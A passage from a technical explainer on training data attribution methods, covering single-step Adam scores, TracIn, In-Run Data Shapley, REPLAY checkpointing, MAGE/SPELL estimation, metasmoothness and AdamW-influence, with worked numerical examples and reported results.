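which is the gradient dot product multiplied by the learning rate, with the measurement's gradient taken after the step.

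One step of Adam gives something quite different. Both averages are empty at the start, so after bias correction m̂ = g and v̂ = g². The step on each coordinate is −η g/(|g| + ε), which is almost exactly η in length unless g is tiny. The derivative of g/(|g| + ε) is

1/(|g| + ε) − |g|/(|g| + ε)² = ε/(|g| + ε)².

The first term comes from the average gradient and the second from the average squared gradient, and they nearly cancel. The score is therefore a dot product in which each coordinate has its own multiplier:

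τ_i = −η Σ_k ∂Φ/∂θ_k · ε/(|g_k| + ε)² · ∂ℓ_i/∂θ_k.

With ε = 10⁻⁸, the multiplier varies enormously:

| Size of the batch gradient on a coordinate | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 25,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9,800 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| 10⁻² | 0.0001 |

The score thus favours examples with a sizeable gradient on coordinates where the batch gradient is close to zero, which can happen when the gradients of different examples cancel. On other coordinates, the length of the step is fixed at about η, so giving one example slightly more weight hardly changes it.

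These derivatives are exact, but they can be useless for predicting the effect of removing an example. Suppose two examples have gradients of 3 and −2 on some coordinate. The batch gradient is 1, and the parameter moves down by η. Raising the first example's weight by 1% changes the batch gradient to 1.03, but the parameter still moves down by η, so the score is almost zero. Removing that example leaves a gradient of −2, and the parameter moves up by η instead. The score can also be far too large when gradients cancel. If an example's gradient of 0.001 exactly offsets the rest of the batch, the predicted shift from removing it is 100,000η, but the actual shift is η.

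Single-step scores are used in practice. The rewards in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) come from one AdamW step on a fresh LoRA adapter for a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Thrush and colleagues also used one step for their larger target model, and found that Adam could train a generator in that setting but SGD failed.

The extreme multipliers arise when the optimizer's state is empty. After many steps, v̂ reflects a long history of gradients, and the current batch barely changes it. The multiplier for a final step is then close to (1 − β₁)/(√v̂ + ε), which divides each coordinate by the typical size of its gradient. With the common settings, the correction from the squared gradient is only about 1% of that multiplier when m̂, g and √v̂ are of similar size.

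A coordinate where v̂ is exactly zero can break the calculation. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so software that applies the chain rule piece by piece may multiply zero by infinity. Ilyas and Engstrom's version of Adam prevents this by including a second small constant inside the square root.

### What cheaper methods leave out

Most of the extra work in exact unrolling comes from the factors I − ηH, which require a Hessian-vector product at every step and the parameters from that step. Methods that need less computation approximate, average or drop these factors.

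**SGD-influence** is Hara and colleagues' term for the change in the parameters when SGD runs without one example. They estimated it using the recursion above with the sign reversed. For a model trained with SGD, this estimate includes the whole first derivative, but the method scaled poorly. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, by 2024 no one had applied exact unrolling to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. For larger models, researchers unrolled only the last pass over the data, which omits the examples' effects in earlier passes.

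A later version keeps the whole run but approximates each Hessian by the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of a single example. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* uses this approximation to give each example a vector, called a data value embedding, that doesn't depend on the measurement. The dot product of this vector with ∇Φ gives the example's score for any measurement without another backward pass.

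**SOURCE**, the method that *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduces, divides the run into a few segments. Within each one, it replaces the changing gradients and Hessians with their averages and treats different steps as statistically independent. The long product then has a short formula. In a direction of curvature h, a segment of K steps multiplies an example's average gradient by

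(1 − e^{−ηKh}) / h.

The table shows this multiplier for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, alongside the multipliers from the inverse-Hessian formula with and without damping.

| Curvature h | SOURCE, one segment | Damped inverse, 1/(h + 0.1) | Plain inverse, 1/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 100 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | infinite |

In flat directions, 100 steps can move the parameters only a limited distance, and damping approximates this limit. The matching damping constant is 1/(ηK), here 0.1, so a larger value corresponds to a shorter run, although people usually tune this constant by hand. The damped inverse-Hessian formula is roughly SOURCE with a single segment.

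With several segments, an effect from an early one shrinks by a factor of e^{−ηKh} in each later segment. SOURCE can therefore score pretraining data for a model that was later fine-tuned. The inverse-Hessian formula cannot do this properly because the final model is no longer at a minimum of the pretraining loss. SOURCE does not account for where in a segment an example appeared. It estimates an average over possible data orders, so it suits average attribution better than single-run attribution. The SOURCE experiments used only six saved checkpoints per run.

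**TracIn** drops the factors altogether. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from the drop in test loss at each step. If every step uses one example, that example gets the credit for the drop, and all the credits add up to the total fall in the test loss over training. For small steps, the credit is approximately

η ∇ℓ_test(θ_t) · ∇ℓ_i(θ_t),

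summed over the example's visits. With batches, each example gets its own share of the dot product. A positive value means that the example lowered the test loss, so the sign is the opposite of an influence score's.

Applying the same accounting to the movement of θ in the two-step example gives A 0.10 and B 0.19. These add up to the 0.29 that the parameter moved, whereas the exact scores add up to 0.28. The totals differ because A's credit leaves out how the later step on B changed A's effect on θ. After that one step, A's exact score is a tenth lower than its credit. With a curvature of 1 and another 49 steps, A's credit would stay at 0.10 while its exact score fell to about 0.0005.

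Pruthi and colleagues defend this way of counting because they consider removal a poor test of influence, since it misses redundant examples. TracIn explains how the loss fell during the run that took place, but it doesn't predict what would happen in another run. On a small network for handwritten digits, the estimated and actual loss changes at individual steps had a correlation of 0.978. This supports the approximation within a step but doesn't test the effect on later steps.

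The practical version, TracInCP, computes the dot products only at saved checkpoints, as if training had visited every example at each one. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* notes that two identical examples then get the same score. Full TracIn almost certainly gives them different scores. A related method, Hydra, also sets the Hessians to zero but uses the test gradient at the end of training instead of the one at each visit.

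**In-Run Data Shapley** divides the credit within each batch more carefully. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a player's average contribution over all the groups that the player could join. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, treat the examples in a batch as players and the change in validation loss from that one step as the payoff. They then add up each example's values over the run. Trying all the groups would take too long, so they expand the loss change around the parameters before the step. The first-order version is TracIn's dot product with the sign reversed. The second-order version adds

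(η²/2) ∇ℓ_iᵀ H_val Σ ∇ℓ_j,

where the sum covers the batch and H_val is the Hessian of the validation loss.

To see the difference, suppose A and B from the earlier example are in one batch, θ starts again at 0, and the validation loss is ½(θ − 3)². The step takes θ to 0.3.

| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order In-Run Data Shapley | −0.300 | −0.600 | −0.900 |
| Second-order In-Run Data Shapley | −0.285 | −0.570 | −0.855 |
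| Exact influence score | −0.270 | −0.540 | −0.810 |

The validation loss actually falls by 0.855. The first-order version uses the slope before the step, which is too steep, and the influence score uses the slope after the step. The second-order version lies halfway between these two scores and accounts for the whole fall. Its extra term also reduces the credit given to near-copies in the same batch, because each copy helps less when the others are present.

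On GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found relative errors below 10% for the first-order expansion and below 4% for the second-order one. Like TracIn's correlation, these figures concern the loss change within a single step. The second-order term uses the Hessian of the validation loss, not the training loss, to describe how examples interact within one update. Both versions still omit the factors I − ηH, so neither follows an example's effect into later steps.

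The method is popular because it adds little computation to training. Since an example's gradient for one layer is the product of the inputs a and the error signal δ, the dot product of two such gradients is (a · a′)(δ · δ′). In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes two dot products of length 1,000 instead of one of length a million, and ordinary training has already computed all the vectors. Computing first-order scores barely changes the running time, while computing second-order scores roughly doubles it.

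This shortcut relies on each update being a sum of the examples' gradients, which is not true of Adam. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restores additivity by holding Adam's state fixed within each step and replacing its scaling with a linear approximation. The resulting scores had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual changes in utility, compared with about 0.74 for the SGD version. Training with this method ran at roughly 95% of normal speed. The scores are still computed one step at a time, so they omit the influence an example has on later steps through Adam's running averages.

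## What exact scores cost

The backward recursion starts from the last training step, so it needs the states of the run in reverse order. A state consists of the parameters and any values the optimizer carries between steps. For Adam, that is three numbers per parameter, or 12 gigabytes for a billion-parameter model at four bytes per number. Keeping every state of a 1,024-step run would take about 12 terabytes.

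### Recovering the training states

The most direct approach is to differentiate the whole training run with a machine learning library. The library records the intermediate result of every operation in every step. Engstrom and colleagues note that this would take terabytes even for a toy classifier of handwritten digits.

Step-wise differentiation saves only the states between steps. During the backward pass, the program loads a saved state, reruns the step that followed it with recording on, differentiates that step and discards the recording. The memory needed for recordings doesn't grow with the length of the run, but the number of saved states does.

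Reversible training undoes the updates instead of saving states. Suppose the optimizer keeps a running sum m of past gradients, with m ← 0.9m + g and θ ← θ − ηm. Given the new θ and m, one can recover the old θ by adding ηm, compute the gradient g there, and recover the old m as (m − g)/0.9. Each division by 0.9 magnifies any rounding error in m, by a factor of about 38,000 over 100 steps. Reversible methods avoid this by storing the parameters in a fixed-precision format, which Engstrom and colleagues say current large-scale training doesn't support. Plain SGD can't be reversed this way, because undoing a step requires the gradient at the parameters one is trying to recover.

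### REPLAY

Engstrom and colleagues designed REPLAY to save a few states and recompute the others. If training is deterministic, as it is in single-run attribution, re-running it from a saved state reproduces the later states exactly. Saving every other state, for instance, halves the storage and adds half a training run of computation.

REPLAY applies this idea recursively. It splits the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then takes the last segment, splits that into k shorter ones, and continues until the segments are single steps. After differentiating through a segment, it deletes the states inside it and moves to the one before. With k = 2 and eight steps, the procedure can go as follows:

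1. Train from θ_0 to θ_8, saving θ_0 and θ_4, and compute the measurement's gradient at θ_8.
2. Re-run from θ_4, saving θ_6 and θ_7. Differentiate through the last two steps and delete both states.
3. Re-run from θ_4 to θ_5. Differentiate through two more steps and delete θ_4 and θ_5.
4. Re-run from θ_0, saving θ_2 and θ_3. Differentiate through two more steps and delete both states.
5. Re-run from θ_0 to θ_1 and differentiate through the first two steps.

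The method stores at most four of the earlier states at once and takes 16 training steps in total, as many as two ordinary runs.

For T steps, REPLAY stores about k·log_k(T) states and runs training 1 + log_k(T) times. The logarithm is the number of times one can divide the run by k before reaching single steps. For T = 1,024 and a billion parameters trained with Adam:

| k | States stored | Storage | Training runs |
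|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 240 GB | 11 |
| 4 | 20 | 240 GB | 6 |
| 32 | 64 | 768 GB | 3 |

Thus k = 4 takes no more storage than k = 2 and about half the computation. These counts are upper limits, because the formulas count some states twice and ignore that each re-run can stop early. For the eight-step example, they give six states and four runs, which is more than it needs. Saving states during the first run, as in the example, reduces the 11 runs for k = 2 to 5.5 and the 3 runs for k = 32 to just under 2.

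Computer scientists call this technique of recomputing states to save memory "rematerialisation". Compilers and differentiation software have used it for decades. Engstrom and colleagues believe REPLAY was the first method to apply this form of it to metagradients of model training. The scores remain exact because the recomputed states are the same as the originals.

Fine-tuning with LoRA makes each state smaller. With 50 million trainable parameters, an Adam state takes up 0.6 gigabytes, and all 1,024 would fit on an ordinary disk.

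### Running time and software

Ilyas and Engstrom report that computing one metagradient takes 3 to 5 times as long as training the model. Part of this time goes to the re-running, and the rest goes to taking a backward pass over a backward pass, which Engstrom and colleagues say takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary one. Their implementation also needed 32-bit arithmetic (or a variant of it), while language models usually train faster in 16-bit. They knew of no second-order version of FlashAttention, a program that greatly speeds up the attention layers in ordinary training.

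Better software has since removed some of this overhead. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, found that every open-source program they checked computed Hessian-vector products in a wasteful way. These programs differentiated backwards twice, as in the formula Hv = ∇(∇L · v), and the second pass needs the stored intermediate results of the first. Their method, MixFlow-MG, asks instead how the gradient changes when the parameters move in the direction v:

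Hv = d/dε ∇L(θ + εv) at ε = 0.

For L = x²y and v = (1, 2), the gradient at the shifted point is (2(x + ε)(y + 2ε), (x + ε)²). Its derivative at ε = 0 is (2y + 4x, 2x), the same answer as before. The program can calculate this derivative alongside the gradient, which is called forward mode, and doesn't have to keep the intermediate results for a second backward pass.

Kemaev and colleagues tested this on language models with 57 to 306 million parameters. Memory for intermediate results fell by about 75% in most configurations and by over 90% in the best. Running time fell by 12% in the median case and by at most 25%. On a graphics processor, total memory for a model with 489 million parameters fell from 180 to 55 gigabytes, which fits on an 80-gigabyte device. That reduction also required saving the gradients from the forward run so that the backward pass didn't have to recompute them.

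These experiments differentiated through only two to eight training steps. MixFlow-MG reduces the memory needed to differentiate each step, but not the memory needed to store the training states. On models with up to 16 billion parameters, it therefore cut memory for intermediate results 10- to 25-fold but total memory only 4- to 6-fold. Kemaev and colleagues suggest combining it with recursive checkpointing like REPLAY's, with spreading the states over many devices, or with reversing the optimizer's updates, but they did not implement these combinations.

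There was also no public program for computing exact scores on large models until *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provided the first open-source implementation of MAGIC, the attribution method built on REPLAY. The library offers both REPLAY's original scheme and one that saves about √T states on disk and holds another √T in memory while working through a segment. For 1,024 steps that means 32 of each, as with k = 32 in the table, and the number of re-run steps grows only in proportion to T. Bergson's documentation page *MAGIC Attribution* gives a much higher figure for this spacing, proportional to T√T. That figure would apply if the program returned to the saved state for every step instead of keeping the re-run states in memory, in which case it would re-run 15,872 steps instead of about 1,000.

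When a model is too large for one graphics processor, training software splits its parameters over several devices and exchanges them during each step. PyTorch, the most widely used training library, could not differentiate this exchange twice, so Bergson includes a patch that makes it possible. Quirke and colleagues used Bergson to score the individual tokens (words or parts of words) in 130 million tokens of fine-tuning text for a 7-billion-parameter model, which took about 1,000 training steps at their batch size. They trained only a LoRA adapter but still used 32-bit arithmetic.

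According to Bergson's *Training* page, as of 2026 the library's developers had not tested the trainer beyond 7 billion parameters and knew of no standard alternative that can be differentiated twice. Approximate methods can handle larger models on similar hardware. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, Bergson handled a 72-billion-parameter model with gradient dot products and a 14-billion-parameter model with EK-FAC.

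### One measurement, many examples

One backward run scores every training example, so scoring 50,000 examples takes hardly more computation than scoring ten for the same training run. But each additional measurement requires another backward run.

TRAK and EK-FAC do most of their computation once, and each additional test example then requires little more than computing its gradient. With N training examples and n test examples, the number of gradients computed is roughly proportional to N + n for TRAK and to N × n for MAGIC.

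Ilyas and Engstrom compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. For one test picture, MAGIC took 15 minutes on an A100, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 5 to 25 hours, or 20 to 100 times as long. The running time of those two methods stays roughly constant as the number of test pictures grows, so MAGIC stops being faster somewhere between 20 and 100 pictures. Scoring all 10,000 test pictures separately with MAGIC would take 104 days on the same processor.

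With stored training gradients, such as the compressed ones of Heo and colleagues, the approximate methods can also be used for measurements chosen after the calculation began. MAGIC has no comparable stored results to reuse, because the measurement affects its backward run from the first step.

Exact scores also require access to the training run. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to exact unrolling that the budget allows, but note that developers of models such as Llama and Qwen publish only the final parameters. Outsiders can therefore compute exact scores for their own fine-tuning of these models, but not for the original training.

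The compute requirements of exact attribution suit reinforcement learning of a data generator, because the reward depends on one measurement of the target model, such as its average loss on a set of test questions. Even over a thousand questions, that average is a single number with a single gradient, so one backward run gives the rewards for thousands of generated examples.

Reusing earlier computation would save little here, because the generator writes new examples after every update and the target model starts a new training run on them. TRAK or EK-FAC would have to compute new training gradients each time, and usually new curvature estimates, for a single query. The exact method also has to start again for each batch of data, so the total compute depends on how long the target model trains between rewards.

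### Scoring many measurements with fewer backward runs

Other uses, such as explaining hundreds of separate model answers, need many measurements. Chen and colleagues developed two methods, MAGE and SPELL, for estimating all the scores from a limited number of backward runs.

Suppose there are k measurements, or queries (this k has nothing to do with REPLAY's segments), n training examples and p parameters. Put the scores in a matrix Y with one row per query and one column per training example. The chain rule splits it into two factors:

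Y = VᵀJ.

V has one column per query, containing the gradient of that query's measurement at the final parameters. J has one column per training example, describing how the final parameters respond to that example's weight. V is easy to compute, but J is far too large. For a network with 10 million parameters and 50,000 training pictures, J has 500 billion entries, while Y has only 50 million even with 1,000 queries.

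A backward run multiplies J from the left by one vector. If the vector is the gradient of a single query, the result is that query's row of Y. If it is a weighted sum of query gradients, Vz, the result is the same weighted sum of rows, zᵀY. One run can therefore measure any mixture of queries, but it doesn't show how much each query contributed.

A forward-mode pass supplies this information. It multiplies J on the right by a vector u of small changes to the example weights, which gives the resulting change in the final parameters, Ju. The dot product of Ju with each query's gradient then gives the effect on that query. Chen and colleagues credit this step to Gunn's *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026). That paper estimates the effect of deleting a few examples by differentiating along chosen directions in the space of example weights, and it includes terms beyond the first derivative.

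Take two queries and two training examples, with true rows (5, 3) and (1, 1).

1. A backward run on the sum of the queries returns u = (6, 4).
2. A forward pass along u returns the dot product of each row with u, which is 42 for the first query and 10 for the second.
3. Dividing by the squared length of u, which is 52, gives each query's share, 0.81 and 0.19.
4. Multiplying u by these shares gives the estimated rows (4.85, 3.23) and (1.15, 0.77).

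The estimates are close because the two rows point in similar directions. In general, both methods project every row onto the space that the measured mixtures span. If a row has a large component outside this space, the estimate leaves it out. Each backward run also needs its own forward pass through training, so a budget of 50 runs takes more compute than 50 runs of MAGIC.

MAGE and SPELL differ in which mixtures they measure. MAGE is designed to minimize the total squared error over the whole matrix. It computes VᵀV, the matrix of dot products between all the query gradients, and measures the mixtures along its leading eigenvectors. These are the mixtures with the longest combined gradients. This works well if J roughly preserves the dot products between query gradients.

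SPELL aims for a high average LDS, in which every query counts equally. Queries with large scores would otherwise dominate the choice of mixtures, so SPELL divides each row by an estimate of its length. The estimate comes from the part of the row already measured, so SPELL follows MAGE for at least the first ten runs. It also sets a minimum length so that one badly underestimated row cannot dominate the next measurement.

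Chen and colleagues tested both methods with 500 queries. On CIFAR-10, they attributed the losses of a 10-million-parameter network on individual test pictures. On TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, they fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter language model on 2,048 passages and attributed its loss on single tokens. To measure the LDS, they retrained each model 300 times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the data. In the table, an error of 0 means perfect reconstruction of Y, and "random" refers to mixtures with random coefficients.

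| Task and backward runs | Error: MAGE | Error: SPELL | Error: random | LDS: MAGE | LDS: SPELL | LDS: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| TinyStories, 50 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| TinyStories, 100 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

With all 500 backward runs, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 on TinyStories. SPELL reached about half of MAGIC's LDS with a fifth of the runs. Choosing better mixtures would not close most of this gap. Chen and colleagues also computed near-ideal directions from the full matrix, which a real user wouldn't have, and these reached only 0.52 on CIFAR-10 with 100 runs. The rows of Y are too varied for 100 directions to capture them all.

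The table also shows that an estimate can have a small reconstruction error and still predict poorly. On CIFAR-10 with 100 runs, MAGE had by far the lowest error but a slightly lower LDS than random mixtures. This can happen because row lengths vary so much, by more than eight orders of magnitude among 1,000 test pictures. The longest quarter of the rows accounted for 99.2% of the sum of squares, so an estimate can be wrong for most queries and still have a tiny total error. With 500 runs for those 1,000 pictures, MAGE reached an LDS of 0.92 on the quarter with the longest rows but only 0.35 on the quarter with the shortest. SPELL reached 0.76 and 0.59 on the same quarters.

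A user can check for this imbalance before doing any backward runs, because ranking the queries by gradient length gave almost the same order as ranking them by row length in both experiments. If a few queries have much longer gradients than the rest, MAGE will mostly recover the scores for those few, and SPELL is the better choice for predicting how removing data affects all the queries.

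## Why scores go wrong: rough training, the wrong optimizer, long runs

An exactly computed metagradient can still be unhelpful. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the metagradients were often infinite and generally did not help improve the training setup. They traced the problem to the training itself, where a small change to the inputs could greatly change the derivative. Approximate scores have further errors, partly because most assume a simpler optimizer than the one that trained the model.

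### Rough training

A model with one parameter shows how an exact score can be useless. The loss ¼(θ² − 1)² has minima at θ = −1 and θ = 1, with a local maximum between them at 0. Suppose the first training step uses an example with weight w and leaves θ at 0.01(w − 0.9). Another 200 steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 then bring θ close to one of the minima.

With w = 1, the descent starts at 0.001 and ends at 1. Raising w to 1.01 moves the start to 0.0011, but θ still ends at 1, so the example's score is practically zero. Without the example, the descent starts at −0.009 and ends at −1. Removing the example therefore changes the final θ by −2, although the score predicts almost no change.

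At w = 0.9, θ starts exactly on the ridge. The curvature there is −1, so each step multiplies a small nudge by 1.1, and the derivative after 200 steps is 0.01 × 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 1.9 million. After about 930 steps of such growth, a derivative that started at 1 would exceed the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Much slower growth caused an overflow in a full pretraining run by Lee and colleagues.

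A training procedure is metasmooth if its metagradient changes little when the example weights, or other continuous inputs, change a little. Checking this for every possible change is infeasible, so Engstrom and colleagues test a single direction v. They train three times, with the inputs at w, w + hv and w + 2hv for a small h, and compare the slope over the first interval with the slope over the second:

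S = |f(w + 2hv) − 2f(w + hv) + f(w)| / h².

With h = 0.1, test losses of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 give S = 0, while losses of 2.00, 2.01 and 1.95 give S = 7. The test doesn't use metagradients, so numerical errors in computing them can't affect it.

A value such as 7 is hard to interpret and depends on the measurement, so a second version of the test compares the trained parameters. Each parameter counts as +1 if it moved in the same direction over both intervals and −1 if it reversed. Metasmoothness is the average of these values, weighted by the size of each parameter's change from the first run to the third, and it ranges from −1 to 1. For example, if one parameter takes the values 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 in the three runs and another takes 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the weights are 0.4 and 0.1, and the metasmoothness is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.6.

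### Making training smoother

Engstrom and colleagues used the second version to compare ways of training ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. The inputs they varied were the pixels of 1,000 training images, not the example weights. Standard configurations were not metasmooth, but several changes helped:

- making the network wider
- applying batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using batch statistics, before the activation function instead of after it
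- scaling down the output of the last layer.

The smooth setup also replaced max pooling with average pooling, whose derivative has no jumps. Max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, so its derivative jumps when a different value becomes the largest.

The most metasmooth configurations came close to the best accuracy, though the most accurate ones were not always metasmooth. In a later experiment, the smooth setup reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for a standard one.

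Metasmoothness also predicted how much Engstrom and colleagues could raise the validation loss by changing the pixels along the metagradient. This shows that the metagradient of a smooth procedure points in a useful direction, but it doesn't test predictions about removing examples. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that those predictions require smoothness, because no additive method can predict well if doubling a small change in an example's weight doesn't roughly double its effect.

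Smoothing also changes the model, so someone who wants to explain a standard model gets exact scores for a slightly different one. One experiment suggests that much of the information also applies to the standard model. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter 2.5% of the training images in a way that would harm the smooth model, and its accuracy fell to 78%. The same altered images lowered a standard model's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%.

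For Adam, the main remedy is to add a constant, ε_root, inside the square root, so that √v̂ becomes √(v̂ + ε_root). The slope of the square root is then at most 1/(2√ε_root), or 500 for ε_root = 10⁻⁶. Lee and colleagues got non-finite scores from a short stretch of training with ε_root = 0, and an LDS of 0.96 with 10⁻⁶.

A constant that is too large stops the model from learning. If a parameter's gradient is typically 10⁻⁴, an ε_root of 10⁻⁶ cuts its steps to about a tenth of their usual length, and an ε_root of 10⁻⁴ cuts them to about a hundredth. With ε_root at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻², Lee and colleagues' 86-million-parameter model solved none of 200 arithmetic problems, compared with 189 after standard training. Engstrom and colleagues found that a much larger constant could even make training less smooth. A much larger or smaller learning rate could do the same, so they chose both settings by measuring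 metasmoothness.

### Starting late

Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first, and treating the result as the starting point, was enough to make the rest of the run smooth. The scores then leave out what the model learned in those first steps. An example used only in those steps gets no score, and one that was also used later gets credit only for the later uses.

When choosing training data, Engstrom and colleagues differentiated with respect to extra weight on an example at a single late step. For an image-and-text model, they used step 2,800 of 3,125 because it gave high metasmoothness. For a 2-billion-parameter language model, they used the step 150 before the end. They used the result to estimate the effect of adding another copy of the example throughout training, although it measures only the effect of slightly increasing the example's weight at that late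 step.

### The wrong optimizer

Deng and colleagues divide the errors of attribution along a training run into three groups:

- **Configuration errors** arise when the formula doesn't match the actual training, for instance in its optimizer, batches, data order or learning rates.
- **Algorithm errors** come from approximations, above all from treating the effect of removing an example as linear.
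- **System errors** come from rounding and non-deterministic hardware, which affect retraining as well.

A log of the run is enough to get the batches, data order and learning rates right, but the optimizer is harder to account for. SGD-influence and data value embeddings assume SGD even when AdamW trained the model.

Deng and colleagues' replacement, AdamW-influence, starts from the batch gradient g at one step and subtracts a fraction ε of the gradient g_i of example i:

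g(ε) = g − εg_i.

Ordinary training has ε = 0, and ε = 1 removes the example from that update. As ε rises from 0, the average gradient m changes at the rate −(1 − β₁)g_i and the average squared gradient v at the rate −2(1 − β₂)g·g_i, where g and g_i are multiplied coordinate by coordinate. These changes alter the parameters at that step, and the method then follows the changes in θ, m and v together to the end of training.

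The scores are still approximate, because AdamW-influence approximates each Hessian the same way the data value embeddings do and, to save memory on larger models, uses only a random subset of the parameters. TRAK's random projections would not work because they mix coordinates that AdamW scales separately. For the two language models, Deng and colleagues averaged the scores over ten such subsets. The method takes about three times the working memory and computation of the SGD version.

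The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in validation loss after removing one example from one update, for models trained with AdamW.

| Model and training data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small perceptron, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
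| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the formula to the optimizer helped in every row and roughly doubled the correlation for both language models. The largest relative gain, from 0.015 to 0.090, has little practical value because scores with correlations this low are nearly useless. The reverse check supports the explanation, since the SGD formula reached 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047 when the perceptron was trained with SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻³.

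These correlations are for removing an example from a single update. GPT-2 trained on each text three times, so a removed text was still used in the other two updates, and the test doesn't show how well the scores would predict the effect of deleting it from the dataset. Each language-model result is also based on only 50 removed examples.

### Learning rate and remaining length

Within each model, the correlation fell as the learning rate rose. Removing an example causes a larger change when the learning rate is higher, and a linear formula is less accurate for large changes. Each later step also adds more error.

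Take a parameter whose gradient is ½θ² and whose original run stays at θ = 0. The curvature there is zero, so the linear formula predicts that a nudge of 0.1 will persist unchanged. In fact, it shrinks:

| Learning rate | Further steps | Predicted θ | Actual θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.095 |

A hundred steps at the lower learning rate make the prediction about as inaccurate as ten steps at the higher one. In real training, a lower learning rate also shrinks the initial nudge, which reduces the error further.

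In Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, a longer run lowered the correlation much more at the higher learning rate. Doubling the number of training texts, which took the run from 48 to 96 steps, lowered it from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 10⁻⁵. On the digit networks, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly when very few steps remained, even at the highest of three learning rates.

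Exact scores have the same problem. When Lee and colleagues computed them using batches of 256 text blocks, the LDS was 0.57 to 0.94 for stretches of 100 training steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. It was also low, at 0.08, with batches of 64 blocks. For a fixed amount of data, though, smaller batches mean more steps, so the experiments don't separate the effect of batch size from that of length.

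### Estimating the error without retraining

Deng and colleagues derived an estimate of the error that needs only the original run. Let d_t be the predicted change in the parameters by step t. The linear formula ignores second-order terms, and on coordinate k the terms it ignores at that step are roughly of size

η_t (‖d_t‖² / √v̂_k + [H_t d_t]_k² / v̂_k).

The first part of the error comes from changes in the curvature of the loss and occurs with any optimizer. The second comes from Adam's squared gradients. The full error at the end of training is the sum of these contributions, each carried forward through the remaining steps. In their tests, Deng and colleagues added the contributions without carrying them forward.

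For 4,992 training examples on each of the two digit networks, at two learning rates, the rank correlations between this estimate and the actual error ranged from 0.83 to 0.89. The estimate takes one extra Hessian-vector product per step. It could be used to flag unreliable scores but not to correct them, because it gives the size of the error in the parameters, not its direction.

Deng and colleagues attribute most of the error that remains after matching the optimizer to linearization, but their measurements don't fully separate linearization error from the effects of the other approximations in AdamW-influence. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the digit networks' parameters hardly change in 78 steps, so linearization should cause little error. With SGD training at that rate, the SGD formula reached 0.969 on the perceptron but only 0.616 on the convolutional network. The more likely cause of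 the lower score is that the formula used only some of the convolutional network's parameters.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

If errors build up with length, a score that looks a few steps ahead may be more useful than one that follows an example to the end of training. Deng and colleagues tested this by selecting data during training:

1. Draw a batch of candidate examples.
2. For each candidate, estimate how using it now would change the validation loss K steps later.
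3. Train on the best candidates and discard the rest.

With a horizon of K = 0, the score covers only the immediate update. A larger K includes more of an example's later effects but also adds linearization error. The digit perceptron experiments kept 32 of every 64 candidates and tried K = 2, 5, 10 and 25. The best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. Since 25 was the longest horizon tried, the best one at the lowest learning rate may be longer.

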